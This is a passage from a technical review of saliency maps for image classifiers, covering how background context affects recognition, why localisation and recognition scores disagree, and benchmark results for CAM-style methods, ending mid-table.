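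The results for pituitary tumours are the most striking. Both networks classified more than 94% of these slices correctly, yet the peak of the map fell on the tumour in only 7.13% of slices with ordinary training and 12.67% with the consistency loss. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may partly explain these low rates. But earlier research had shown that a classifier can predict the tumour type in this collection from information outside the tumour, including the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. Pituitary tumours grow in one place at the base of the brain, so a network may be able to identify them from the surrounding anatomy. Akter and colleagues do not claim that their networks used this shortcut, and they did not test for it by hiding the tumours.

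The study used one dataset, one network design, one explanation method and one random seed, so it can't show how much the results would vary with different random starting weights. The random crops could be as small as 8% of the picture and may sometimes have cut out the relevant anatomy. Akter and colleagues did not measure consistency, the one property the loss directly targets.

### A better map from the same decisions

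The worry with all these results is that training may move the map without changing what the classifier relies on. The duck network shows how easily this can happen. Suppose we penalise any part of the class activation map outside the object box. Training could lower the weight of water by 1 for both classes, from 1 to 0 for "duck" and from −1 to −2 for "hen".

The map for "duck" now has all its mass on the bird, up from 40%. The map for "hen" still shows only the bird. Both logits have fallen by the same amount, from 10/9 to 4/9 for "duck" and from −2/9 to −8/9 for "hen". Softmax depends only on the difference between them, so the probability of "duck" is still 79%. The probabilities for every other picture are also unchanged, even though the localisation score is now perfect.

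A recognition score based on probabilities would show the problem, since hiding the water still cuts the probability to 50%. Ross and colleagues' penalty would also pick it up, because it uses probabilities instead of logits. But real networks have many more ways to improve a map without changing their decisions, and no single penalty is likely to prevent them all.

### Tests that change the background

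Ordinary test accuracy can't show whether the network now relies on the bird instead of the pond, because the ducks in the test pictures are on ponds too. A better test is to separate the object from its usual background, for example by using pictures of ducks on lawns. Accuracy on those pictures should rise if training has taught the network to use the bird, but stay the same if only the map has moved, as it would in the altered duck network.

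Rao and colleagues ran this test with photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Land birds were always on land and water birds always on water in the training pictures, but either kind could appear on either background in the test pictures. With boxes on just 1% of the training pictures, the mass-share penalty raised accuracy on water birds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%. The guidance therefore changed the network's decisions as well as its maps. But with only two possible answers, 56.1% is still close to guessing, and the network was probably still using the background.

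Pillai and colleagues' results include a similar test. They tried their ImageNet networks on UnRel, a collection of images of objects in unusual situations, such as a person riding a giraffe. Consistency training raised the mass share from 51.66% to 74.20%, but accuracy fell from 40.66% to 38.25%. Pillai and colleagues present this as a sign that their better explanations carry over to unusual backgrounds. It is at least as good a sign that the networks' reliance on context did not change, since a network that depended less on context should have classified these images more accurately.

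Newer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, raise the same problem. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) reward such a model for correct answers and for keeping the mass of its saliency map inside a box around the relevant part of the picture. The pointing game score rose from 24.49% to 38.63%. Some of this gain came from the rest of the training, since a version without the map reward reached 32.58%. The map reward also improved average performance on nine benchmarks by 1.5 percentage points. A model trained with the map reward alone scored only 0.6 points below the full method, which suggests that the map is connected to something useful.

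Gong and colleagues describe the result as more faithful reasoning, but they measure faithfulness by agreement with the human box, which is usually called plausibility. Their main experiments don't include pictures with changed backgrounds. The benchmark gains are real, but they don't show that the model answers from the boxed region and ignores the rest.

In the most thorough test so far, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (*Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, November 2026) pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that usually went with the class, or a colour tint over the whole picture. At test time they assigned the shortcuts at random. They also showed the networks the clothing without the shortcut and the shortcut without the clothing, to test directly what each network could recognise.

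They compared two ways of using the same human outline $B$ of the object. One penalises the map, and the other adds training pictures $x_B$ in which only the object is visible:

$$L_{\text{map}} = \sum_i M_i (1 - B_i), \qquad L_{\text{object}} = \text{cross-entropy}\big(f(x_B), y\big).$$

The second formula is the ordinary classification loss for the network $f$ with the right label $y$, and it involves no saliency map. Penalties on the map raised the mass share by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Even that is a high estimate, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy with random shortcuts. Training on object-only pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less.

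The map improvements also carried over unevenly to other explanation methods. Training used the plain gradient, and maps from other gradient methods improved by a similar amount, but maps from methods that hide parts of the picture improved less. This fits the small change that Pillai and colleagues found with a second explanation method. The choice of map can also affect accuracy. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) reports that replacing Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, raised accuracy on one unfamiliar collection from 39.04% to 44.50%.

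In one case, Dembinsky and colleagues used all their penalties together to counter a corner square that strongly predicted the class. The network became more accurate on images with random squares, recognised more objects without the square, and produced maps that fell more on the object. But the maps became less faithful, as measured by removing pixels in order of importance. The original maps had highlighted the square, which accurately showed what a bad classifier was relying on. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the training moved the maps further towards the object than it moved the network's behaviour.

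The clothing pictures are artificial, but Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, had found a similar split in chest X-rays. For one task, detecting enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one hospital collection, and in the test set 90% came from another. For the other, detecting pneumonia, they reversed the link between the disease and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. A network that relied on either shortcut would do badly on the test. Accuracy here is the AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and the IoU compares a gradient map with the region that should matter:

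| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scramble the pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Match internal features with and without scrambling | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalise the gradient of the difference between logits | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

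On the pneumonia images, the method with the best maps classified no better than guessing, and the most accurate method had worse maps than ordinary training. On the heart images, scrambling the pixels outside the region of interest gave the highest accuracy without improving the maps. The samples were fairly small and some results varied a lot between runs, but the findings do not fit well with the idea that improving a classifier's maps improves its accuracy.

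Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. A scanner can alter the whole image, including the heart, so no outline can separate its effect from the disease. Dembinsky and colleagues had the same difficulty with the colour tint, as their object-only pictures helped much less when the shortcut also covered the object. For such shortcuts, changing the training data may work better than guidance about where to look. When Viviano and colleagues drew sick and healthy patients equally from both hospital collections, for both training and testing, a classifier trained in the ordinary way detected enlarged hearts with an AUC of 0.93.

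## How much classifiers recognise from the background

The duck network, which gets 60% of its score from the water, is an invented example. Researchers test how much real classifiers recognise from the background by changing the object and the background separately and measuring the effect on accuracy. These experiments don't use saliency maps, so their results can also help to judge the maps.

### Swapping the background

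Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds, and also made versions with only the object or only the background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's pictures of these nine classes gave the following results, where guessing would give 11%:

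| Picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% |
| Object on black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong class | 71.2% |
| Background only, object replaced by a black silhouette | 55.8% |
| Background only, object box filled with strips of background | 43.6% |
| Background only, object box filled with black | 34.0% |

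This network classifies images much better from the object than from the background, but with the background alone it is still roughly four times as accurate as guessing. Xiao and colleagues measure dependence on the background by pasting objects onto backgrounds from the same class and from a random class, then comparing accuracy. This network's accuracy is 14.3 points lower with the random backgrounds. The original images would be a poor baseline, because pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. Pasting lowered this network's accuracy by 6.4 points even when the new background came from the same class.

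A ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes had a gap of only 6.0 points, and its accuracy from the background alone was 17.8%, not far above guessing. Xiao and colleagues found that narrower classes and more training pictures, the two causes they had suspected, explained little of the difference. Networks that did better on ImageNet generally did better on backgrounds alone, but they were also harder to mislead with a wrong background.

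Xiao and colleagues estimate that a network trained on a smaller set of pictures needed the background to recognise about 35% of pictures, because it recognised the original but failed when the object was on a random background. That is probably too high, since even pasting objects onto backgrounds of the right class cut this network's accuracy from 86.0% to 73.8%. They also found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made a network report the background's class. This figure is based on the worst background for each object in a large collection, and a typical wrong background causes far fewer errors.

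### Adding noise to one or the other

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise to either the object or the background instead of cutting and pasting. They collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures, grouped the pictures into ten classes such as ship, bird and deer, and compared the accuracy of many networks at seven noise strengths.

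Some networks tolerate noise better than others wherever it falls, so the raw difference in accuracy could mislead. If $a_{\text{obj}}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{\text{bg}}$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar{a}$ their average, relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}.$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible with that average. For example, accuracies of 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object give an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. The value is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does, and negative when it lowers accuracy less.

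On average, networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background, but this varied a good deal by class. For ships and birds, noise on the background often did more harm. In pictures where the Grad-CAM map missed the object, Moayeri and colleagues found water and coasts for ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders for birds.

Training also affected how much networks depended on the background. ResNets trained to resist adversarial examples depended on it more than ordinary ResNets, which surprised Moayeri and colleagues because earlier research had linked background reliance to weakness against such attacks. Networks trained with contrastive learning, which teaches them to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones, also depended more on the background. Transformers relied more on the object as the noise grew stronger. A background usually has more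 pixels than an object and so receives more noise in total, but the results were similar when Moayeri and colleagues corrected for this.

### Newer networks

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *How Far Is Too Far?*, which tested 35 networks, including CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and used a program to fill the gaps with plausible scenery. A person supervised the process and rejected pictures with traces of the object. This tests the background more cleanly than covering the object with a black box, because it leaves no visible hole.

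Six representative networks recognised the missing object in 13.3% of these pictures on average. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the background gave the networks a lot of information. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. When Bersch and colleagues showed the objects without any background, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original pictures.

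They also pasted objects into scenes that suited them more or less well. To measure this, they used the final layer of a classifier, which has one row of weights $u_i$ for each class. The distance between two classes is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert u_j \rVert},$$

which is small when the classifier weighs the same features in similar ways for both. Bersch and colleagues averaged this distance over ten classifiers, after putting them on a common scale, and applied it to the pasted object and the object originally in the scene. From the closest pairs to the most distant, accuracy fell in all 35 networks, by 9 to 19 points. The average fall was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after they allowed for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each scene and cutout.

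The steady decline is partly expected with this measure. A pond that raises the score for "duck" should also raise the scores of classes with similar weights, making objects from those classes somewhat easier to recognise. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance by how similar the classes' pictures looked, or by their positions in a dictionary-like hierarchy of words, accuracy fell and then rose again as distance increased. The steady decline also doesn't hold for every background. For 76 of the 260, accuracy tended to rise with distance, and these were more often human settings than natural ones.

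Bersch and colleagues' analysis of one transformer, ViT-B/16, suggests that the background can lead the network to the wrong class even when it has detected the object. In some of its errors, many individual patches still indicated the right class, which was among the network's final top five guesses in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that used the positions of those patches to choose between the top two guesses raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although the researchers chose the rule's settings on the same pictures they used to measure the gain.

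Image-text encoders, which learn from pictures and their captions, depend on the background too. Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, compared three ways of training such an encoder with the same ViT-B/16 design and the same data. They trained a simple classifier on top of each one and used Xiao and colleagues' test pictures. The last column subtracts the third from the second:

| Encoder | Original | Same-class background | Random-class background | Gap |
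|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-style | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.26 |

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that their own method, LeVLJEPA, is the least sensitive to the background. But they measure each drop in accuracy from the original pictures, so it includes the damage from pasting. The gap in accuracy between the two pasted versions is very slightly smaller for SigLIP than for LeVLJEPA, and all three models are close. Their gaps also fall between those of the two ResNets from 2020, so the move to transformers and captions has not obviously removed the dependence on the background.

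According to Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, links between objects and their backgrounds can still mislead CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2. To address this, they used artificial pictures to train an encoder to separate objects from backgrounds. On Waterbirds, which has the same design as Rao and colleagues' test with pasted birds, accuracy exceeded 90% even for the worst combination of bird and background. A network can therefore learn to ignore a background cue that was perfectly reliable in the labelled training pictures, if it gets suitable training on other pictures.

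### Keeping only the object box

The Opti-CAM team approached the question through recognition scores. Zhang, Torres and colleagues used the human object box itself as a mask on ImageNet pictures and measured how much of its confidence VGG-16 lost. They then did the opposite and kept only the pixels outside the box. They also divided each saliency map at the edge of the box and tested the two parts separately. These are some of their results, in percent:

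| What the mask keeps | Average drop (lower is better) | Average gain (higher is better) | Average increase (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object box | 67.2 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Everything outside the box | 44.0 | 2.8 | 16.3 |
| Grad-CAM, whole map | 15.0 | 15.3 | 40.4 |
| Grad-CAM, inside the box | 72.6 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| Grad-CAM, outside the box | 52.1 | 6.0 | 19.4 |
| Opti-CAM, whole map | 1.4 | 66.3 | 92.5 |
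| Opti-CAM, inside the box | 62.5 | 8.7 | 18.6 |
| Opti-CAM, outside the box | 34.8 | 25.8 | 47.1 |

By all three scores, the surroundings are a better explanation than the object. The outside part of the map had the smaller average drop for all eight saliency methods. For Opti-CAM, the outside part raised the classifier's confidence above its original level on 47.1% of pictures. Zhang, Torres and colleagues conclude that a network's decision depends on the context as well as the object, and that localisation and classifier interpretability are not necessarily aligned.

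That conclusion is reasonable. The numbers also seem to support a much stronger one, that VGG-16 recognises objects mainly from their surroundings, but something other than the scenery probably helped. Without the object box, the classifier's confidence dropped by 44.0% on average, so it kept 56%. This is hard to reconcile with the other experiments. Bersch and colleagues' networks identified the missing object in only 13.3% of pictures, and the ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 classes was right in only 17.8%, even when the options were nine broad classes. Confidence and accuracy are different quantities, and VGG-16 is an older network, but the gap is still very large.

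The two masks keep very different amounts of the picture. One map in the study highlights almost every pixel equally, and 28.5% of its mass is inside the object box, so the average box must cover a little over a quarter of the picture. Keeping only the box therefore blackens nearly three quarters of the picture, while keeping only the rest blackens just over a quarter. The divided maps have the same problem, since only 32.0% of Grad-CAM's mass was inside the box. Comparing the object box with boxes of the same size elsewhere in the picture could separate the effect of area from that of content.

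Black pixels can also change the result, because any replacement for the missing pixels adds evidence. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a green patch, which might suggest grass and raise the score for "giraffe". Black is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Xiao and colleagues' ResNet-50 recognised 84.1% of objects on black, and Bersch and colleagues got similar results with black, white and noisy surroundings. But VGG-16 might react more strongly to black, especially to a large rectangle with sharp edges.

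The outline of a missing box shows the size and proportions of the object, and a tall, narrow hole is more likely to have held a bottle than a bus. Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on pictures with the object box removed. Because its training pictures had no useful background, they attribute its better-than-chance score to the size of the box. A silhouette probably reveals more, which would help to explain why scores in their main experiment were higher with black silhouettes (55.8%) than with black boxes (34.0%), though the silhouettes also left more of the background visible. VGG-16 was not trained on pictures with holes, so it may have used the outline less.

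The picture may also contain parts of the object outside the box, or an unannotated second object of the same class. Xiao and colleagues removed such pictures from their background-only test set by hand. The black fill could make the surroundings look more or less useful than they are, while all the other effects would make them look more useful. The object-box study is therefore good evidence that recognition scores can favour the background, but it doesn't reliably measure how much VGG-16 depends on it.

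### Cropping instead of masking

Dabkowski and Gal proposed a recognition score that gives the opposite verdict. They draw the tightest rectangle around the highlighted region, cut it out, enlarge it to the size the classifier expects and record the probability of the class. If $a$ is the rectangle's share of the picture's area and $p$ is the probability, the saliency metric is

$$s(a,p) = \log\big(\max(a,\, 0.05)\big) - \log p.$$

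A lower score is better. The first term lowers the score for a small rectangle, and the second raises it for a low probability. The minimum of 0.05 prevents a tiny rectangle from producing an extreme score. Cropping leaves no black fill or hole, although enlarging the crop may stretch the object.

With GoogLeNet on ImageNet, object boxes drawn by people scored 0.284, where lower is better. The best saliency method, Dabkowski and Gal's own, scored 0.318, a central rectangle covering half the picture scored 0.645, and the whole picture scored 1.366. By this measure the object box is an excellent explanation, but by average drop the same kind of box does worse than the part of the picture outside it.

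Most of the disagreement comes from the metric's reward for small area, which average drop doesn't have. Above the minimum area, the metric is $\log(a/p)$, so halving the area makes up for halving the probability. For the whole picture, the area term is zero and the 1.366 comes entirely from the probability. If the typical object box covered 34% of the picture, the boxes would score 0.284 without any change in the probability. If the boxes were smaller than that, the classifier was less confident about the object alone than about the whole picture, and the object still got the better score.

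The saliency metric also can't test the surroundings as the object-box study did, because the tightest rectangle around everything outside the box is the whole picture, including the object. The score of 1.366 therefore doesn't measure how much GoogLeNet recognises from the background alone.

The duck grid shows both effects. On the whole picture, the probability of "duck" is 79%, so the metric is $-\log 0.79$, or 0.24. The object box covers two of the nine cells, and without the water the probability falls to 50%. The metric is then $\log(0.222/0.5)$, or −0.81, which is a much better score even though the network can't distinguish a duck from a hen on that crop. The bottom row of water scores slightly better still, at −0.86 or lower, because it covers a third of the picture and keeps the probability at 79% or more. The metric therefore favours compact regions, and a small patch of background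 can beat the object if the patch is informative enough.

A smaller region doesn't always score better in practice either. When Zhang, Torres and colleagues computed the saliency metric for their comparison with VGG-16, the map that highlights almost everything scored 1.07, better than Opti-CAM (1.34) and Grad-CAM (1.39). Cropping to the regions those two methods highlighted reduced the classifier's confidence enough to outweigh the benefit of a smaller area. Dabkowski and Gal had found the reverse for their maps with GoogLeNet, perhaps because their maps gave better rectangles.

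### Useful context and misleading shortcuts

Whether a classifier is at fault for using the background depends on where people will use the classifier, so we can't judge this from even an exact measurement of background use. A background cue is useful context if it still predicts the class there, and a misleading shortcut if it doesn't. Water is a sensible cue for a camera that counts birds on a lake. But in a farmyard, where ducks and hens walk on the same ground, a classifier that depends on water will make mistakes.

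*Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the surroundings helped a network label an object correctly and another where they caused a mistake. The paper studies networks that label every pixel in a picture. Its method hides everything except one object, then looks for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the network's original label for that object. In a street scene, the network used a motorbike to label the person on it correctly as a rider. This is reasonable, because being on a motorbike is what makes someone a rider. In another picture, the network labelled a cow on a road as a horse. The method highlighted the surroundings responsible, and when Hoyer and colleagues removed them, the network labelled the cow correctly.

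The background can help or hinder recognition, depending on how clearly the object shows. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested vision-language models with the background removed and with the object masked by a silhouette. Removing the background helped when the object was clear, probably because it removed distractions. When the object was masked, the models did better with the background than without it. Blurring the background gave the best results overall. Xiao and colleagues note that people also rely more on the surroundings when an object is blurred or distorted.

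On ordinary test pictures, the background usually helps. Xiao and colleagues found that it misled their network in about 3% of cases, but seemed necessary for a correct answer in 35%. Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on pictures with random backgrounds from 53.6% to 71.5%, but lowered accuracy on the originals from 86.0% to 73.2%. Some of that loss may come from training on pasted pictures, but some probably comes from ignoring useful context. Whether such training is worthwhile depends on the backgrounds in the pictures the classifier will be used on.

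A saliency map can't show whether a classifier is using the background as context or as a shortcut, because it describes one decision on one picture. Dabkowski and Gal imagine a classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow alone, much as the husky classifier recognised wolves. A map that highlighted the snow would be faithful, but it would look the same whether the classifier was going to be used in the Arctic or in a zoo. To tell context from shortcut, one needs to know how often snow and polar bears appear together in the new place, which the picture doesn't show.

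A heatmap may not reliably show whether a classifier depends on the background. Moayeri and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the object to a similar extent in networks whose sensitivity to the background differed widely. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) found that in a ViT-B/16, the patches most similar to the network's summary of the picture were mostly background. Yet hiding up to 70% of the picture, starting with those patches, did not reduce accuracy, while hiding the least similar patches reduced it sharply. The paper suggests that information about the object had spread into the background patches during training. A heatmap of these similarities would seem to show that the network relied on the background, although it could classify pictures without most of it.

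## Why localisation and recognition scores come apart

A network trained on photographs labelled only with what they show gets no information about where the object is. If pond water helps it to predict the label "duck", training does not push it to use the bird instead. Junsuk Choe, Seong Joon Oh and colleagues turned this observation into a proof, first in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* and then in the journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. They studied weakly supervised localisation, which means finding objects with a system that has learned only from such labels. This is usually done with a saliency map, so the proof also helps to explain why a faithful map can get a low localisation score.

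### A patch classifier trained on whole pictures

In a network with the simple ending that class activation maps need, the logit is the average of the cells in the map. Choe and colleagues treat each cell as the output of a small classifier that sees one patch of the picture:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} f_c(x_{ij}).$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the patch and $f_c(x_{ij})$ is its score for class $c$, which equals $M_c(i,j)$ in the class activation map. Training compares only the average patch score with the label, so every patch of a duck photograph contributes to the score for "duck", including patches that show only water.

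The patch classifier learns how likely a picture containing a given patch is to have the label "duck". A localisation score tests whether the patch is part of a duck. A picture containing a patch of water can be very likely to have that label, even though the water is not part of a duck.

### When no threshold separates the duck from the pond

Choe and colleagues make assumptions that favour the map. Every patch shows one cue from a fixed list, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, water or sky, and each cue always belongs either to the object or to the background. The map gives each patch the exact probability of the label "duck" given its cue, which a real network could only estimate. To find the duck, one keeps every patch whose probability reaches a chosen threshold.

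Their lemma states that some threshold keeps all of the object and none of the background if and only if, for every object cue and every background cue,

$$\alpha = \frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{object cue})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{background cue})} \geq 1.$$

The proof is short. Suppose the ratio is at least 1 for every pair of cues. Then the weakest part of the duck scores at least as high as the strongest piece of background, and a threshold between them separates the two. Now suppose instead that some threshold works. Every object cue reaches it and no background cue does, so no background cue can score higher than an object cue, and the ratio is at least 1 for every pair. (With a ratio of exactly 1, the two cues tie and no threshold can separate them. Choe and colleagues exclude ties by assuming that the probabilities vary continuously, which is a little awkward with a fixed list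 of cues.)

Even one weak part of the object can break the condition. In the duck grid, the cell with the duck's head is 0 and the water cells are 2, so any threshold low enough to keep the head also keeps the water cells.

An example with invented numbers shows where the probabilities come from. Suppose a collection of pictures contains these patches:

| Cue | Part of the duck? | Patches in duck pictures | Patches in other pictures | Probability of "duck" |
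|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Yes | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| Water | No | 2,000 | 500 | 80% |
| Feet | Yes | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| Sky | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

A threshold of 60% keeps the whole duck but also the water. A threshold of 75% still keeps the water and loses the feet, and one of 85% leaves only the head. Choe and colleagues split the ratio for feet and water into two parts:

$$\alpha = \frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water})} = \frac{p(\text{feet} \mid \text{duck})}{p(\text{water} \mid \text{duck})} \div \frac{p(\text{feet})}{p(\text{water})} = \frac{50}{2000} \div \frac{75}{2500} \approx 0.83.$$

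The first fraction compares how common feet and water are in duck pictures, and the second compares how common they are in all pictures. Choe and colleagues illustrate the problem with duck photographs from Flickr, which show far more lake than feet. That alone doesn't make the ratio low, because if such feet appeared only in duck pictures, the probability of a duck given feet would be 100%, however rare the feet were. In the example, the 25 similar feet in other pictures, perhaps of geese, help make the ratio low.

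Choe and colleagues conclude that no weakly supervised method can locate the object correctly in such a case. The lemma proves something narrower, because it covers only methods that apply a threshold to the probability for each patch. A method that also assumed objects to be compact and connected might do better. In a real network, each cell's output also depends on far more than the pixels beneath it, so the cell over the feet could respond to the body above. But the lemma does show that knowing exactly how well each patch predicts the label isn't enough to find the object, so a map could report these probabilities without error and still fail the localisation test.

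### Adding ponds without ducks

We could raise the ratio in the formula either by collecting more duck pictures that show feet or by adding background pictures with water but no duck. Suppose we add photographs of empty lakes that contain 1,500 patches of water. The probability of "duck" given water falls to 2,000 out of 4,000, or 50%, while the probability given feet stays at 67%. The ratio rises to 1.33, and a threshold of 60% now separates the duck from everything else.

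Choe and colleagues propose this as a direction for research but did not test it. They think it could help particularly with a popular collection of pictures of 200 bird species. Every picture contains a bird, so a network can classify well using only some parts of the bird.

The remedy works by changing the classifier. A network trained with the images of empty lakes would learn that water is poor evidence for a duck, so a faithful map would be less likely to highlight the water.

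### A head without a body

A map can also get a low localisation score even when the classifier ignores the background. If the classifier recognises a duck from its head alone, a faithful map covers only the head. This map scores well in the pointing game and on mass share, but a box around the head has a low IoU with the box around the whole duck.

Researchers have tried to make networks use more of the object. Hide-and-Seek hides random squares of the training pictures, so the network can't always rely on an animal's head. Adversarial complementary learning (ACoL) adds a second classifier. The first finds the highest-scoring region, ACoL erases that region from the feature maps, and the second has to recognise the object from what remains. Published results suggested steady progress. The share of bird pictures with both the right class and a good box rose from 49.4% with CAM to 62.3% with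 a later method, and on ImageNet it rose from 43.6% to 48.7%.

Choe and colleagues found that a broader map doesn't necessarily give a better box. In one duck photograph, the CAM map peaks on the face, while the Hide-and-Seek and ACoL maps spread over the body. But at the best threshold for each map, the boxes differ much less than the maps do. A box depends only on which pixels reach the threshold, so a low threshold on a peaked map can select the same region as a high threshold on a flat one. Earlier studies often used a fixed threshold, usually 20% of the maximum, so they partly measured how flat the maps were.

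### Plain CAM against its successors

To compare the methods fairly, Choe and colleagues tested CAM and five later methods with three CNNs on three collections: ImageNet, the 200 bird species and OpenImages, a set of everyday photographs. For each combination they tried 30 random settings and chose the best one with a small set of annotated pictures that they kept apart from the test pictures. The comparison took about 9,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. They scored boxes on ImageNet and average precision over pixels on the other two collections, and neither score depends on a fixed threshold. These are the averages over all nine combinations of network and collection:

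| Method | Localisation score | Change from CAM | Classification accuracy | Change from CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 64.5 | – | 67.3% | – |
| CutMix | 64.0 | −0.5 | 66.9% | −0.4 |
| Self-produced guidance | 63.6 | −0.9 | 65.3% | −2.0 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 63.1 | −1.4 | 70.1% | +2.8 |
| Attention-based dropout | 62.7 | −1.8 | 62.0% | −5.3 |
| ACoL | 60.8 | −3.7 | 69.6% | +2.3 |

No later method beat plain CAM on average, though some did better in particular cases. For example, Hide-and-Seek gained 3.5 points on the birds with ResNet-50 but lost 4.9 on the same birds with InceptionV3. The order at the top also depends on how one scales the maps. When Choe and colleagues divided each map by its maximum without first subtracting the minimum, CutMix scored 0.2 points higher than CAM, a gap small enough to call a tie.

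A blob in the centre of every picture, regardless of the picture or the classifier, scored 50.5, so CAM's 64.5 is a real but modest improvement. Choe and colleagues also trained a network directly on the few annotated pictures they had used to choose the settings, and it scored 72.3. For someone who only wants to find objects and has even a handful of annotated pictures per class, a classifier's saliency map is probably the wrong tool.

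They also tested several methods designed to explain classifiers. On OpenImages, CAM scored 60.5 and the plain gradient 54.8. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over progressively darker copies of the picture, scored 57.5. SmoothGrad scored 44.4, below the centred blob's 46.7. That is a good reason not to use SmoothGrad for drawing outlines, but the score doesn't measure whether its maps are faithful.

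Newer methods have made some progress. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Shakeeb Murtaza and colleagues compared CAM with methods published up to 2023. The best of them on ImageNet gives a transformer an extra input that gathers information about where the object is. Its boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 on 70.12% of pictures, compared with 64.06% for CAM. CAM used a ResNet-50, so some of the difference may be due to the network.

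### Better classifiers with worse boxes

Hide-and-Seek and ACoL improved classification on average but made localisation worse. Choe and colleagues suggest valuing the two methods as ways to train classifiers. In their results, better classification generally did not come with better localisation.

The average gains in classification came almost entirely from VGG-16 on the birds, where plain CAM training reached an accuracy of only 50.1%. Hide-and-Seek raised this to 75.9% and ACoL to 71.8%. Across the other eight combinations, neither method improved accuracy on average, so the results are weak evidence that these methods generally make better classifiers. In the VGG-16 case, however, localisation fell by 4.2 points with Hide-and-Seek and by 10.0 points with ACoL, even though accuracy rose sharply.

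The scores also diverged during training. For the conference version, Choe and colleagues kept the version of each network that localised best. Many of these came from early in training, before the network had learned to classify well, and their accuracy on the birds ranged from 26.8% to 74.5%. Further training improved localisation in most cases, but in a few, including CAM on OpenImages, it made the classifier's maps worse at finding objects. Choe and colleagues later decided that the early peaks were mostly noise, because localisation fluctuates a lot at first and the highest of many fluctuating scores is partly due to chance. They used the fully trained networks in the journal version.

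Murtaza and colleagues found a similar conflict without relying on early peaks. When they chose each method's settings by classification accuracy instead of by annotated boxes, every method's predicted boxes got worse. The most accurate classifier therefore won't necessarily give the best map for finding objects.

The older "right class and right box" score combines recognition and localisation, so it can rise even when the boxes get worse. Suppose one method names the class correctly in 60% of pictures and draws a good box in 60%, while another gets the class right in 80% and the box in only 50%. If getting the class right and getting the box right are independent for each method, the first scores 36% and the second 40%, so the second looks like the better localiser although its boxes are worse. Something similar happened when Choe and colleagues tested ACoL with InceptionV3 on the birds.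 The combined score rose from 40.4% with CAM to 46.8% with ACoL, but the share of good boxes with the class given fell from 62.1% to 59.5%.

### Opti-CAM's boxes

Opti-CAM, which searches for the mixture of feature maps that best preserves the class score, had far better recognition scores than Grad-CAM on three of the five measures. Its localisation scores are mostly worse. Zhang, Torres and colleagues report these results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percent, shown here beside the average drop:

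| Method | Box accuracy (higher is better) | Localisation error (lower is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Mass share (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.2 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 33.3 | 12.2 |
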